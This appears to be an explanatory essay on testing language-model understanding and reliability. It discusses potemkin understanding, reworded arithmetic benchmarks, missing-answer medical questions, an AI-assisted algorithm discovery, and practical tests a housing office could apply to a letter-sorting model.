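Exams work reasonably well for people, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake. Examiners choose questions that catch the usual misconceptions. If a model can misunderstand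 a concept in ways that no person does, those questions may not reveal the misunderstanding.

To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as short poems. An interpretation f gives each text the value 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

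if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So nobody with a human misconception gets all of S right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets all of S right but its interpretation differs from f*. The name comes from the story of Potemkin villages, facades with no houses behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often language models fail to use concepts they can define. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to apply the concepts they had defined, they misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 27.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed in 40% of their attempts to write an example and 40% of their attempts to edit one. For instance, GPT-4o correctly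 explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly labelled them as not rhyming.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent. They asked a model for an example or non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classification contradicted its earlier answer 32% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. In a third test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected grade in 31% of cases.

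*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, disputes the assumption about people, arguing that students can memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it is making a mistake that people also make. The post also points out that the study has no human scores for comparison, although the post's author doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time.

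Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this. When they required several correct classifications as well as the definition, models that met this standard did only modestly better on further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right in only 60% of cases.

Another weakness of the two 40% figures is that they come from tasks that require producing or changing examples, while the formal definition is about judging them. A person may recognize a good sonnet but be unable to write one. Some of the tasks were also hard. In game theory, a model might have to construct a table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and a player's best strategy uses specified probabilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all the game theory writing tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed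 none of those about psychological biases. This spread suggests that the results depended on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the models' grasp of the concepts.

The evidence that models go wrong in unusual ways is stronger than the evidence for these exact rates. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. Models can answer in both directions when the facts are in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores the facts, not in a failure to grasp the relation. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) warns that a model might judge "a person breathing" plausible but "a dentist breathing" implausible, an error that an examiner who tests people would never think to check for.

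### Reworded arithmetic problems

Models now score at least 80% on many older benchmarks, but they often score lower on new ones. As *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) notes, the new benchmarks may be harder, or contamination may have inflated the old scores. Rewording old questions helps to distinguish these explanations, because the reworded questions are about as hard as the originals.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. They also made versions with an added clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average".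 The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not reasoning logically but trying to replicate steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and the researchers concede that the drops in scores are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable.

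Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study with 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of those eight. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

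Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused much larger drops. One explanation for those drops is that school problems rarely include a number the pupil doesn't need, so the models had learned to use every number. Some people may have the same habit. But in another problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what he should pay now, o1-preview calculated last year's total, which is harder to excuse as a reasonable reading of the question.

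Later tests suggest that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested new irrelevant clauses, and its figures imply that they lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points. Plain filler containing a number lowered it by 5 to 7 points, and filler without digits had no measurable effect. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from the presence of a stray number, and the rest from the number's apparent relevance. According to *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% of their accuracy on school problems in Bengali when two irrelevant facts were added.

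### When the right option is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The researchers reasoned that a model that relies on medical reasoning should do as well as before, because the reasoning required has not changed.

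All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. The test had only 68 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but most are too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the drops show pattern matching instead of reasoning, because people also find such questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. In its own tests of 28 models, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 91% to 66%. The students and the models answered different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but drops of about this size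 evidently occur in people too.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the least wrong one. This strategy works on ordinary exams but fails when every specific option is wrong. The proposal also fits Tam and colleagues' finding that performance fell least in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer first and then check whether it is listed. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, which encourages comparing the options.

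Results for a newer model also fit this explanation. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 90% on one set of medical cases when each had two answer options, and 78.5% when each had four. If it could reliably answer 80% of the cases and chose at random on the rest, it would score 90% with two options and 85% with four. Its actual score with four was lower, so some of the extra wrong options must have caused it to miss cases it would otherwise have got right.

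Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with missing answers. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where that option was wrong. Part of what the model learned was to choose "none of the above" more often, which a test with only the first kind of question would not have shown.

### A problem nobody had solved

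In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that had defeated researchers for decades. They should not have been able to do this if they could only repeat reasoning steps from their training data. One of the problems was about minimum spanning trees. The task is to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, given the cost of laying a cable between various pairs of them. Computer scientists have long had good methods for this, but they did not know whether any method that makes no random choices could always finish in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links.

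On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with such a method. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the paper that month in a blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen".

The model cannot have remembered the answer, because nobody had found it. It very likely combined known techniques, as human researchers do. Associations between topics might have suggested which techniques to try, but the method has to work for every possible network, so all its steps must fit together. This is strong evidence that at least one current system can go well beyond the problems in its training data, and a strong reason not to apply the 2024 conclusion about arithmetic to current models.

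The result is compatible with Mitchell and Krakauer's expectation that models will do best where there is a lot of recorded knowledge, since researchers have written a great deal about algorithms of this kind. But we can infer little from it about how often the same model would misread a tenant's letter. Reading letters is much easier, but the model would do it under very different conditions.

### Long reasoning and checkable answers

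A mathematical system can make many attempts, and someone can check the results. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 1,000, and a checker rejects every invalid one. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one valid proof is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The whole process nearly always finds a correct proof, but the first attempt is wrong 99.9% of the time. These numbers are invented, and current models do far better at most tasks. But published discoveries include only attempts that passed checking, so they don't show how reliable an unchecked answer is.

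Checking also exposes lucky answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a set of logical conditions could all be true together. A model that says "yes" too readily can score deceptively well on such questions, so the test also required models to assign "true" or "false" to every variable, which a program can check against the conditions.

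Long reasoning helps even when nobody checks the result. The two reasoning models in the medical study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models also did better than most others on tests about what people know and believe. Their advantage was largest on a test that gives credit only if a model answers every question of a given type correctly. In *DAGGER* (2026), the score of a small model not trained for reasoning fell from 53.7% to 13.0% when distracting details were added to one set of Bengali arithmetic problems, although the model wrote out its steps. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B had the best overall score, 71.4%, but used much more computation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not get worse at simple arithmetic with distractors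 when they reasoned for longer.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can make it less accurate. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that doing so lowered one medical model's accuracy by 5.7 points. A model that reasons at length may still give different answers to the same question. In *QSTRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about space and time, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was right 78% of the time on one group of questions, but got only 67% of them right on all three tries.

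Models with similar names can differ greatly in how much they reason. In the same test, GPT-5 produced an average of 4,149 tokens per question, and GPT-5.1 only 24. If a company's model has solved a famous problem, an instant reply from the company's chatbot may still come from a different model, with almost no reasoning and no checker. In that case, the solution is weak evidence that the reply is right.

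### Whether trust needs understanding

One view is that understanding doesn't matter for trust as long as the system is reliable. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies X-rays. Nobody thinks it understands vision, but hospitals can rely on it for the kinds of images on which its performance has been measured. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Block's imaginary machine understands nothing, but it would be perfectly reliable within its hour of conversation. People who understand a task also make mistakes, so an employer could reasonably choose whoever or whatever had the better record, even if an alternative understood the task more deeply.

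Users can also measure reliability, using a calculation that has no equivalent for understanding. If the housing office tests the model on 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 letters only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The best argument on the other side is that a test record covers only the kinds of cases it came from, and people use language models for requests that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a tenant writes that an alarm keeps sounding and everyone in the flat has a headache, which could mean carbon monoxide poisoning. If only one letter in 10,000 is like this, a sample of 300 will almost certainly contain none, and failing on such letters would hardly change the model's overall error rate. Staff would expect a colleague to recognise the danger because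 the colleague understands why some repairs are urgent. To expect the same of a model, they need reason to think it responds to the danger and not just to the words that urgent letters usually contain.

For a narrow task whose cases stay much the same, measured reliability is enough. For broader tasks or more varied cases, evidence that the model understands helps but is not sufficient. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model may have a good mechanism and still use a poor one to answer the next question. When a mistake would be serious and the case is unlike those tested, someone has to check the answer itself.

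### What a careful user can test

The housing office cannot trace circuits, but it can write better tests. It might start with new items, such as last week's letters, and have staff record their own decisions before they see the model's. New items can reveal when a score depends on memorised test questions, which is why Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new items for their study of retained accuracy. But new letters do not reveal shortcuts, because they contain the same telltale words as last year's.

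The office can test the model with pairs of similar letters. One letter might say "Water is coming through the ceiling" and its partner "Water was coming through the ceiling until your plumber came on Monday." The office should give credit only if the model flags the first and not the second. A model that reacts to the word "ceiling" will fail, as will one that flags everything. When Li and colleagues tried a new prompt on GPT-5.4, its accuracy rose by 9 points on questions where a hidden constraint applied, but its paired selectivity did not improve. They also found that when a model used as a grader was told about the constraint, it marked nearly all the correct answers wrong on questions where the constraint did not apply. Staff should therefore grade the pairs themselves.

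The answer should stay the same when an item is reworded. To check whether answers depend on wording or layout, staff can rewrite a letter in slang, add a sentence about the weather, or change the order of the categories the model chooses from. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, shuffling the answer options changed 59.1% of a medical model's answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends such tests for medical models because a final-answer score does not show whether a recommendation would survive a change of wording. Staff can also send the same letter several times, unchanged, to see how much of the variation is chance.

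Finally, the office can give the model an instruction that conflicts with its familiar task. It might tell the model not to flag broken lifts, even when the tenant writes "emergency", because another contractor deals with them. A model that flags these letters anyway is doing the familiar task instead of the one it was given. As with the instruction failure rate, staff should count only letters that the model sorts correctly under the normal instruction.

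These tests cover only the kinds of letter that staff thought to include. Someone should therefore keep reading a random sample of the letters the model does not flag, because nobody would otherwise notice mistakes in them.
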